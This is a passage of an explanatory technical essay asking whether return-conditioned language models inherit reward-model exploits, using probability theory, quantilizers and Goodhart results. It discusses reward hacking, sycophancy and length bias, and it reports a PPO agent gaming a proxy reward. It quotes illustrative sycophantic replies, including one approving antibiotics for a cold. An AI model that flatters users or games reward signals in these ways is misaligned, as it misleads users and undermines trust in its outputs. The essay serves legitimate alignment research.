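# Do return-conditioned models inherit reward model exploits?

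## What is a return-conditioned model, and what would it mean for it to inherit an exploit?

A return-conditioned model is a generative model that learns from examples paired with their scores, then takes a score as part of its instructions. If a user requests an answer worth 9 out of 10, the model produces something like the examples that scored 9. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and the "return" is the total reward it collects over a run. Early return-conditioned models played games and moved simulated robots. Later ones write text or make images, and their scores often come from a reward model, a second network that learns from human or AI judgements to estimate the quality of an output as a number.

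Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model trained to raise its score from a reward model tends to learn those mistakes. A return-conditioned model only learns to predict examples labelled with scores. This might avoid the problem, but the labels already contain the reward model's mistakes, so the model might still reproduce them when someone requests a high score.

### How a reward model learns, and how it errs

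Comparing two answers is an easier job than grading one, so most reward models start from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or a strong language model, sees a prompt with candidate answers and picks the best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early case for language: it fitted a reward model to human choices among four candidate texts and then trained a language model against it. The usual method today works with pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which gives each answer a score r and sets

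P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 2 points thus means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins. The network is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. This formula uses only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the scale has no natural zero. A score of 4 can be judged only against the scores of other answers to that prompt, which is awkward when users can request a score.

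The proxy score is the score a reward model gives an output. The gold score is the rating the proxy is meant to predict, from a better judge, either people or a stronger model. An exploit is a feature of an output that raises the proxy score without raising quality.

Reward models acquire exploits partly because training reinforces any feature that predicts the annotators' choices. Long answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and length is much easier for a network to detect than helpfulness. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe length as a shortcut and note that a reward model relying on it can still look nearly perfect on held-out comparisons, because the shortcut works there too. Other exploits arise when the model accurately learns a bad preference from the annotators.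 In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that if annotators like agreement, even a reward model with unlimited data and capacity will favour it, so more comparisons from the same annotators would not help.

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer reads: "Six minutes, then straight into cold water." Another reads: "Boiling an egg is a simple but rewarding skill, and the ideal time depends on your preferences. For a soft yolk, around six minutes is a good guideline. Once the time is up, consider moving the egg to cold water, as this helps to stop the cooking." The longer answer teaches the cook nothing more, but a reward model with length bias scores it higher. Shen and colleagues plotted score against length for 4,000 outputs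 of a fine-tuned model and found a strong correlation.

Some newer reward models favor short answers over long ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer (about 171 words on average), a padded correct answer (about 477) and an incorrect one. An unbiased reward model would rank the concise and padded correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. The oldest of the five ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. A model could exploit such a reward model by writing short answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) accordingly defines length bias as a preference in either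 direction, though most of the literature means the preference for long answers.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user might write that they have a cold and are fairly sure leftover antibiotics will clear it up. A good answer would explain that viruses cause colds, antibiotics do nothing against viruses, and rest and fluids are the better plan. A sycophantic answer would be "Good thinking, catching it early makes all the difference. A short course should have you back on your feet." A reward model biased toward sycophancy scores the second answer higher.

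The bias is common but not universal. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored that suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts that contained a false belief. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers did on the majority.

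Length and flattery are the best-studied exploits, but there are many others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with an admission of doubt.

### Best-of-n sampling and PPO

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the language model itself unchanged, but it does change how likely each answer is to reach the user. Shapira and colleagues give the exact change relative to the base distribution, which is the distribution of outputs before any selection or training on the score. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution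 becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. No answer can become more than n times as likely, so one that the base model would write once in a billion attempts will still almost never appear.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and another network estimates what score to expect. The update makes an answer's tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) more probable if the answer scored above the estimate and less probable if it scored below. A clipping rule cancels the update for any token whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. The updated model then writes new answers, and the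 cycle repeats. Developers also subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one distribution has moved from another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the penalty for an answer is β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original probability. Shen and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The whole procedure, from human comparisons to PPO, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both PPO and best-of-n sampling can lead to overoptimization, in which the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

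### The return-conditioning recipe

Return conditioning uses the same reward model at a different point, before training starts:

1. Collect a dataset of outputs. They may come from people, from a model or from both, and bad ones are useful.
2. Score every output with the reward model.
3. Attach the score to its output, either as a number or as a special token that stands for a range of scores. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) used two tokens, "good" and "bad", with a threshold between them. *Quark* (2022) ranked its outputs, cut the ranking into quantiles and gave each quantile a token.
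4. Train a model to predict each output, token by token, from the prompt and the attached score.
5. At use time, supply a new prompt together with a high target score, which is the score or range of scores that the user requests.

The training step is ordinary supervised learning. The model receives the score as an input, and the loss measures only how well it predicts the text that carried that score. A terrible answer with a low label is as useful for training as a brilliant answer with a high one. No update makes an output more likely because it scored well. If training succeeds completely, the model reproduces the distribution of outputs that carry the requested label, whatever those outputs are like.

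The egg answers show why that last clause matters. Suppose the dataset contains both, the short one with a low label and the padded one with a high label, along with thousands of similar pairs. The model learns to write briefly after a low label and to pad after a high one. It learns this without being rewarded for padding, because padded answers follow high labels in its training data.

### Where the idea came from

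The recipe began as an attempt to get the results of reinforcement learning using supervised learning, which is simpler. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving a network rewards as commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time", instead of having it predict them. Any past behaviour can serve as training data, because one can label it afterwards with the command it fulfilled. A single run of 1,000 time steps yields roughly half a million examples, one for every stretch of time within it. Schmidhuber also wanted the network to go beyond its experience, and suggested, for example, commanding it to get twice the largest reward achieved so far.

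Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that a mediocre run is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a model on the data collected so far, requests a high return, records what the model actually earns, adds that run to the data and raises the targets. The results were respectable, though they acknowledged a significant gap to the best reinforcement learning methods.

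*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) dropped the loop and used a fixed set of recorded runs. It represented each run as a sequence containing, for every step, the return still to come, the state and the action, and trained a GPT-style network to predict the actions. At test time, the desired return works like a prompt, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

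The Decision Transformer paper also tests whether its model does more than imitate the best part of its data, by comparing it with plain imitators trained on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data by return. On most tasks the Decision Transformer was competitive with the best of these imitators. It scored 67.6 on a simulated hopping task, against 65.9 for the top-10% imitator, and 74.0 on a walking task, against 80.9 for the top-25% imitator. This is early evidence that requesting a high return amounts to selecting the high-return part of the data. Another example in the paper is slight evidence against this. A model trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths, and a path assembled from pieces of several walks need not appear whole in any of them.

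Return conditioning was easy to extend to text because a language model already takes its instructions as tokens. *Quark* used a loop like that of Kumar and colleagues, sampling new text under the highest reward token, scoring it and adding it to the pool. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* put the labels in the training documents. In an Atari game, the return is the game's own score and is correct by definition, but a reward model's score is a guess at what a judge would think, and it can be wrong in the same direction thousands of times.

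### What inheriting an exploit would mean

A return-conditioned model inherits an exploit if requesting a high proxy score makes the exploit more frequent than it is in the base distribution. This can happen without quality falling, since high-scoring answers may be both more accurate and more padded. Whether the gold score also drops depends on how much genuine quality increases along with the exploit.

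It is tempting to reason that no optimizer pushed on the score and that there is therefore nothing to worry about. The trouble is that "optimization pressure" covers several different things. Shapira and colleagues use the phrase both for the strength of RLHF training and for the n in best-of-n sampling, though only the former changes the model. Three meanings need separating:

- **Gradient updates towards the score** alter the model's weights so that its outputs score higher.
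- **Selection** makes high-scoring outputs more likely by reweighting what the base distribution already produces.
- **Search** changes a model step by step towards higher scores, and it can reach outputs that the base distribution almost never produces.

| Method | Gradient updates towards the score | Selection | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | No | Yes | No |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
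| Return conditioning on fixed data, target within the observed range | No | Yes | No, if the model has learned its data well |
| The same, target above the observed range | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Return conditioning with repeated sampling, scoring and retraining | No | Yes | Yes |

The boundary between selection and search is less sharp than it looks in the table. Shapira and colleagues note that the ideal solution of RLHF with a KL penalty also reweights the base model's outputs, multiplying the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Best-of-n sampling can multiply an output's probability by at most n, but the RLHF factor has no such fixed limit, so a weak penalty can make a once-in-a-billion output common. PPO reaches such outputs by sampling repeatedly from the model as training changes it.

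Selection alone can bring out a bias. Shapira and colleagues divided prompts containing a false belief into those where the reward model scored agreement higher on average and those where it scored correction higher. When they ran best-of-n sampling without updating the language model, sycophancy rose with n in the first group and fell in the second. So we can't conclude much from the lack of gradient updates in return conditioning. The open questions are how its selection affects a given exploit and when search is reintroduced, whether through a target above anything in the data or through a loop like *Quark*'s.

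Whether a return-conditioned model inherits an exploit should depend on whether the exploit appears in its training data. People and language models often produce padding and flattery, so the reward model has scored many instances, and the return-conditioned model can learn to associate these features with high labels. Other exploits are absent from the data. For example, a reward model might give an enormous score to an answer that repeats "I hope this helps!" forty times, an error that went uncorrected in training because no annotator ever compared such an answer with a sensible one. PPO might sample a weak version of this answer by chance and then optimize toward stronger ones. A return-conditioned model that has never seen the phrase repeated has no example linking the repetition to a high label, and could produce it only by extrapolating.

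Rare exploits fall in between. If one output in 10,000 contains some trick, and the trick always puts the output in the top 0.1% of scores, a tenth of the outputs in that top group contain it. A user who requests the top 0.1% would get the trick in one answer out of ten, if the model had learned what the label means from so few examples.

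## What does asking for a high score do to the outputs?

A perfectly trained return-conditioned model reproduces the distribution of answers labeled with the requested score. The effect of a high target score on its outputs therefore follows from probability theory alone. Because this idealized training adds no errors, any exploit must come from the scores and the data. The base distribution here is the distribution of all answers in the scored dataset, regardless of who or what wrote them.

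### The conditioning formula

Fix a prompt, and write p(y) for the base probability of an answer y and r(y) for its proxy score. A user requests a score of at least t. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | r ≥ t) = p(y) · P(r ≥ t | y) / P(r ≥ t).

A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so P(r ≥ t | y) is 1 if the answer reaches t and 0 if it doesn't. The usual notation for this is 1[r(y) ≥ t]. The denominator is the share of base answers that score at least t. Calling that share q,

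p(y | r ≥ t) = p(y) · 1[r(y) ≥ t] / q.

Answers below the threshold disappear, and every answer above it becomes 1/q times as likely, where q is the original probability of passing. The factor is the same for an answer that barely passes and for the best-scoring answer in the dataset, so if one passing answer was three times as common as another before, it still is.

The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average, over the new distribution, of the log of the ratio of new probability to old. That ratio is 1/q for every answer that remains, so the divergence is −ln q. Requesting the top half of answers gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, requesting the top tenth gives 2.30, and each further factor of ten adds 2.30.

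This formula depends only on q. A reward model that counted commas would produce the same 2.30 nats at the top tenth as an excellent one, so the KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved but not which features changed. For a given score, q also varies between prompts, because scores have no natural zero. A score of 4 might put an answer in the top third for one prompt and in the top ten-thousandth for another, so asking for a 4 would produce a KL divergence of 1.1 nats on the first prompt and 9.2 on the second.

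### What rises along with the score

Let g be any measurable trait of an answer, such as its word count, or 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Its average among the passing answers is E[g · 1[r ≥ t]] / q. Subtracting the base average E[g] gives

change in g = Cov(g, 1[r ≥ t]) / q,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the trait tends to occur in answers that pass. Every trait that correlates with passing becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted it. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance for sycophancy under RLHF. The trait can also be the gold score, whose covariance with passing may have either sign.

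Suppose 20% of the base answers to a prompt flatter the user, and 25% of the flattering answers and 6.25% of the others score in the top tenth. Out of 1,000 answers, that is 50 of the 200 flattering ones and 50 of the other 800. A user who requests the top tenth therefore gets flattery half the time, up from a fifth. The identity gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.03, and dividing by 0.10 gives a rise of 30 percentage points. Flattery becomes more common because it makes a high score more likely, even though three quarters of the flattering answers miss the top tenth.

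The effect of a stricter request depends on the scores further up. One simple assumption is that the scores of the non-flattering answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the flattering answers follow the same curve shifted up by 0.86. This reproduces the 25% and the 6.25%, and it gives:

| Request | KL divergence (nats) | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
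| None (base distribution) | 0 | 20% |
| Top half | 0.69 | 30% |
| Top tenth | 2.30 | 50% |
| Top hundredth | 4.61 | 70% |
| Top thousandth | 6.91 | 82% |

A modest bias in the average score can therefore dominate the extreme scores.

A less obvious consequence of the covariance identity is that a trait can become more common in the outputs without affecting the score. Conditioning on a high score reproduces the kind of answer that scored well, including its incidental traits. If the people who wrote the most accurate cooking answers in a dataset also happened to use British spelling, requesting a high score would make "flavour" more common, even if changing an answer's spelling did not change its score.

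A feature's overall correlation with the score can also mislead, because the identity involves only the chance of passing. Suppose a user wants a wedding toast. Half the toasts in the data are safe and score 6. The other half attempt a joke. One in five of these toasts has a joke that works and scores 9, and the other four score 2. Joking toasts average 3.4, so joking correlates negatively with the score. A request for at least 6 reduces the share of joking toasts from 50% to 17%, but a request for at least 8 raises it to 100%.

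### Best-of-n sampling as a variable threshold

Best-of-n sampling reweights the same base distribution less abruptly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its effect from score quantiles. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base distribution scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. The probability that the best draw is exactly y is therefore F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. When every answer is improbable, this is approximately y's base probability p(y) times the factor n·u^(n−1) that Shapira and colleagues give for an answer at score quantile u.

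Best-of-n sampling is threshold conditioning in which the threshold is the runner-up's score. Once that score is known, the winner is a random draw from the base answers that beat it. On average, 2/(n+1) of the base distribution scores above the runner-up, which is 18% for n = 10 and about 7% for n = 26.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n−1)/n. It gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and reaches 2.30 nats, the divergence for a top-tenth request, at n ≈ 26. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n sampling always returned the better one, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability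 of the most likely output is far below 1, which is usually true for a paragraph of text but not for a yes-or-no answer.

High values of n take a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) went up to n = 12,500, which is only about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on an A100 GPU. A return-conditioned model could in principle reach 8.4 nats with a single sample, by targeting the top 1 in 4,600. The burden moves to training, where only one example in 4,600 scores high enough to train the model on such a request.

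### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks quite different, because its objective mentions no conditioning. It seeks the model π that maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where E[r] is the average score of the model's outputs and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution is the exponential reweighting that Shapira and colleagues describe:

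π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best model is π* itself.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence. The factor exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, favouring some outputs over others, and π* is the posterior. Training with the penalty is then a form of variational inference, which searches for the closest available approximation to a posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023)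 similarly treats the reward as a log likelihood, and adds that a stronger penalty means a smaller update.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by the estimated odds that an annotator prefers A. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of the estimated preference odds.

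Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also note that exponentiating the reward is one of several ways to turn it into evidence. If a dialogue system must never curse, one can multiply p(y) by 0 for outputs that contain a curse and by 1 for all others, then renormalize. This is the conditioning formula with "contains no curse" in place of "scores at least t".

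Return conditioning and KL-penalized reinforcement learning aim at posteriors from the same prior, but they convert scores into evidence differently. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* connects the two with one formula, which replaces return conditioning's hard 0 or 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ((r − t)/α). As α shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes a sharp threshold at t. If t grows very large while α stays fixed, the curve becomes proportional to exp(r/α) over the scores that occur, which gives the reinforcement learning posterior with α in place of β.

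Korbak and colleagues say the Bayesian view also separates two errors, choosing a bad target distribution and approximating a good one badly. If an exploit survives perfect training, the fault is in the target, and a better optimizer or a longer training run would only reproduce the exploit more faithfully. The formula describes the target, which actual PPO runs may not reach. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why the average score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

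### The three reweightings at the same distance

The table sets all three methods to 2.30 nats to show how much the shape of the reweighting matters. It uses the bell curves from the flattery example.

| Method | Setting | Factor applied to an answer's probability | Largest possible factor | Share that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold conditioning | q = 0.1 | 1/q above the threshold, 0 below | 10 | 50% |
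| Best-of-n sampling | n ≈ 26 | n·u^(n−1) | 26 | about 55% |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning, at its optimum | β ≈ 0.5 | exp(r/β)/Z | No fixed limit | about 58% |

All three methods more than double the rate of flattery, and the differences between them are small by comparison. Conditioning therefore gives little protection against a common exploit like this one. The methods differ because threshold conditioning treats every passing answer alike, while the other two favour the highest scores, where flattery is most concentrated. The reinforcement learning optimum also has the highest average proxy score of the three because it maximizes that average for a given KL divergence.

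The three methods have very different effects on rare answers with extreme scores. In the bell-curve example, an answer with a score of 5 becomes 10 times as likely under the top-tenth request, almost 26 times as likely under best-of-26 and about 1,500 times as likely under the reinforcement learning optimum. The gap would widen if the reward model gave some strange answer a score of 50. Threshold conditioning and best-of-n sampling would treat it like any other answer at the top of the ranking, while the reinforcement learning optimum would make it vastly more likely because its weighting grows exponentially with the score.

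Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves best-of-n sampling unchanged, because only the ranking matters. The same is true of asking for the top tenth. The exponential formula also depends on the magnitudes of the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

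Best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized reinforcement learning are otherwise similar. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that they become equivalent asymptotically, and *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes best-of-n sampling as almost sampling from the reinforcement learning optimum. This similarity is an average over outputs, so the two methods can still assign very different probabilities to very rare outputs.

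### Which optimization problem conditioning solves

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that conditioning exactly solves an optimization problem, even though it never computes a gradient of the score.

Russo considers a system that takes a series of actions and then either succeeds or fails. For a language model, an action is the next token, the state is the text so far, and success might mean scoring above some threshold. Success conditioning means choosing each action with the probability it had among the runs that succeeded. Russo proves that this rule maximizes a first-order estimate of the gain in the success rate, subject to a limit on how far the action probabilities may move. This makes it a trust-region method, in the same family as PPO. The limit is on the χ² divergence, the average squared deviation from 1 of the ratio between new and old probabilities.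 PPO's relatives limit a KL divergence instead, and their users choose the limit by hand, whereas in success conditioning the data determine it.

Russo uses the term action-influence for a measure of how much the chance of success varies with the choice of action. To calculate it, divide the standard deviation of the success chance by its mean, then square the result. Russo proves that the action-influence, the χ² distance moved and the relative improvement are equal in every state.

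The top-tenth request can be used to check that the relative improvement, the χ² divergence and the action-influence are equal, if a whole answer counts as one action. The success rate rises from 10% to 100%, a relative improvement of 9. The request makes a tenth of the answers 10 times as likely and rules out the rest, which gives a χ² divergence of 9. Before the request, success has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the action-influence is (0.3/0.1)² = 9.

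Conditioning on a high score improves results only slightly when the choice of action has little effect on the score. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who starts by choosing at random and then conditions on success raises their success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is only 1% of the improvement they would get from always playing the better machine.

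The χ² limit restricts rare actions much more than a KL limit does. Russo shows that when an action has a small base probability δ, a fixed KL budget allows its probability to rise to the order of 1/ln(1/δ), while a fixed χ² budget allows only the order of √δ. If the base distribution produces an output once in a million attempts, a KL budget of 2.30 nats would let some other method raise it to about 20% of all outputs, and a χ² budget of 9 would allow about 0.3%. Conditioning on the top tenth raises it to one in 100,000 at most. Conditioning can therefore increase a rare exploit's frequency far less than the KL divergence alone would allow.

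The theorem assumes that success is yes-or-no, the conditioning is exact, the behaviour that generated the data stays fixed, and success is possible from every state, however unlikely. Russo gives one result for imperfect training, which applies to text generation. If the trained model's loss on successful answers exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from the ideal one by at most √(Δ/2). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points therefore requires an excess loss of at most 0.02 nats over the entire answer, which is very little for an answer of several hundred tokens. Real models may come much closer to the ideal rate than this bound guarantees.

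Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. In a return-conditioned model, however, success is defined by the reward model's score, so the guarantee covers only that definition of success. The paper treats such labels as proxies and compares them with labels that reflect the true objective. The ratio of the first-order gain from the proxy labels to the gain from the true labels equals the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, multiplied by the correlation between the advantages that the two kinds of label assign to actions. A high threshold can help by distinguishing more sharply between actions, but it can also do harm by rewarding the wrong ones.

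Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine have volatile payouts that average 0.5, and one pays close to 0.9 every time. Moderately high thresholds pick out the reliable machine and do better than the faithful labels. Very high thresholds favour the volatile machines, which occasionally pay more than 0.9, so the true average payout falls. The joking toasts follow the same pattern.

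Russo also shows that imitating successful answers can optimize the score. If a model generates answers and takes one gradient step towards imitating the successful ones, that step points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for training a model on rewards by gradient ascent. If the model generates fresh answers after every step, the two procedures are identical up to the step size. If it keeps training on the original answers, it settles at the original distribution conditioned on success. The fixed dataset, more than the supervised loss, therefore keeps return conditioning from becoming reinforcement learning.

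### The quantilizer bound

AI safety researchers studied threshold conditioning, under the name quantilization, before anyone applied it to language models. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximize a flawed objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an agent that picks a random action from the top n% of some trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take. If the actions are answers and the objective is the proxy score, the quantilizer samples from p(y | r ≥ t). The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls an appropriately conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer. A commenter adds that if the training data include rewards, one can condition on the top 5% of them.

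Taylor's main result limits the harm. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative and that the score may have missed entirely. Then

E[c | r ≥ t] = E[c · 1[r ≥ t]] / q ≤ E[c] / q.

The expected cost is at most 1/q times its base value, which is 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. The bound holds for every reward model, even one designed by an adversary. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher expected score.

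This is a strong guarantee for rare harms. If one base answer in 100,000 recommends a lethal dose of some medicine, then at most one in 10,000 answers from the top tenth does, however highly the reward model scores them. But the bound is useless for common exploits. If 20% of base answers flatter the user, the bound is 200%, so every answer in the top tenth could be flattering.

The bound also depends on the base distribution being acceptable, and it covers only one choice at a time. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a user requests a top-tenth reply ten times in a conversation, each reply becomes at most 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten replies can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The bound therefore gives much less protection against harm that comes from the combination of replies.

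*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the benefits that the proxy fails to measure. Without that limit, the discarded actions might include some whose unmeasured benefits outweigh everything else, so plain imitation of the base distribution has the better guarantee.

Carey also ran small experiments in three environments where the proxy reward differed from the real goal. The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the top-scoring fraction of human-played runs, which is close to return conditioning with a single label. In the hopping task, the robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. A PPO agent leaned forward and fell over. Reinforcement learning agents also gamed the proxy in the other two environments, and the quantilizers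 beat them on the real goal in all three.

The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation of all the runs. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, while imitating larger fractions made little difference. In a car-driving task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even though pinball was the one environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers could only approximate the top fraction of the base distribution because they were working from samples. For instance, the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping runs is 38 runs.

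### Requesting a threshold and requesting an exact score

Many return-conditioned models take a specific score rather than a minimum. The formula changes only slightly:

p(y | r = s) = p(y) · 1[r(y) = s] / P(r = s).

The KL divergence is −ln P(r = s), so it is large when the requested score is rare, whether that score is high or low. Reward models output numbers with many decimals, so almost every answer to a prompt has a different score, and developers usually round the scores or sort them into bins. With ten equally filled bins, the KL divergence is 2.30 nats for every request, including a request for the worst bin. Requesting the top bin is the same as requesting the top tenth of answers. *Quark*'s highest reward token therefore works as a threshold, whereas a numerical label such as "7" excludes answers that scored 9.

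Asking for any score above a threshold is equivalent to mixing requests for each exact score above it, weighted by how common that score is. Above a high threshold, higher scores are usually rarer, so most answers score not far above it. In the bell-curve example, the top tenth of answers begins at a score of 1.53. Answers with exactly that score flatter the user 39% of the time, compared with 50% for the top tenth as a whole and about 69% for answers with a score of exactly 3. A user who asks for the highest available score may therefore get an exploit considerably more often than one who asks for "good" answers, even from the same data.

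Exact requests are also more likely to fall where there is little data. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained a language model to write chemical formulas from lists of desired properties. On average, a single attempt satisfied more than 95% of the requested properties. They then defined 24 reward functions over the properties, worked out the ideal combination of properties for each, and requested it directly. On average, this beat their own method, which steers the model with many sampled property combinations, weighted by their rewards.

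For 4 of the 24 functions, however, the direct request earned less than that method or reinforcement learning. These functions called for one property to be high and another low, although the two normally rise together, so few training molecules had that combination. In two cases reinforcement learning earned more than the supposed ideal by producing valid molecules with properties far outside the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman couldn't say whether this was reward hacking or legitimate optimization.

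## Can a higher requested score mean lower quality?

Requesting a high score raises the proxy score by construction. The effect on the gold score depends on the reward model's errors. To separate the two, write the proxy score as a sum,

U = V + X,

where V is an answer's quality (its gold score, on the same scale) and X is the reward model's error. An answer can score 3 because its quality is 3 and the reward model judged it correctly, or because its quality is 0 and the reward model overrated it by 3 points. With perfect training, a request for a 3 returns both kinds in the proportions that the data contain, and their average quality is E[V | U = 3].

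As the requested score goes up, this average can rise more slowly than the score, stop rising, or fall.

### Quality can rise more slowly than the score

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

Quality and error are statistically interchangeable here, so on average each supplies half of the score. Requesting a score of 2 returns answers with an average quality of 1, and requesting a 4 returns answers with an average quality of 2. If the variances differ, quality supplies an average share of Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), so with a more accurate reward model, average quality is closer to the requested score.

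Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. For example, the students who top one exam were partly lucky, so they usually do a little worse on the next. Alignment researchers call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this example, the top tenth of answers by proxy score have an average quality of 1.24, while the top tenth by true quality would average 1.75. Even so, requesting a higher score still gets better answers.

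The error may also depend on the quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where the two are jointly normal. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the slope of 1/2 becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Quality still follows a straight line whatever the covariance, so it can't rise and then fall. The line slopes downward only if a + c is negative. The score would then correlate negatively with quality even on ordinary answers, which a developer would probably notice.

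### Quality can stop rising

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but height is not. If two strangers have an exceptionally large combined height, both are probably tall. If they have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other may have ordinary wealth.

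Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that quality can end up in the position of the second stranger. Their Theorem 5 assumes that quality and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In the limit, the answers that pass an extreme threshold are no better on average than the base distribution.

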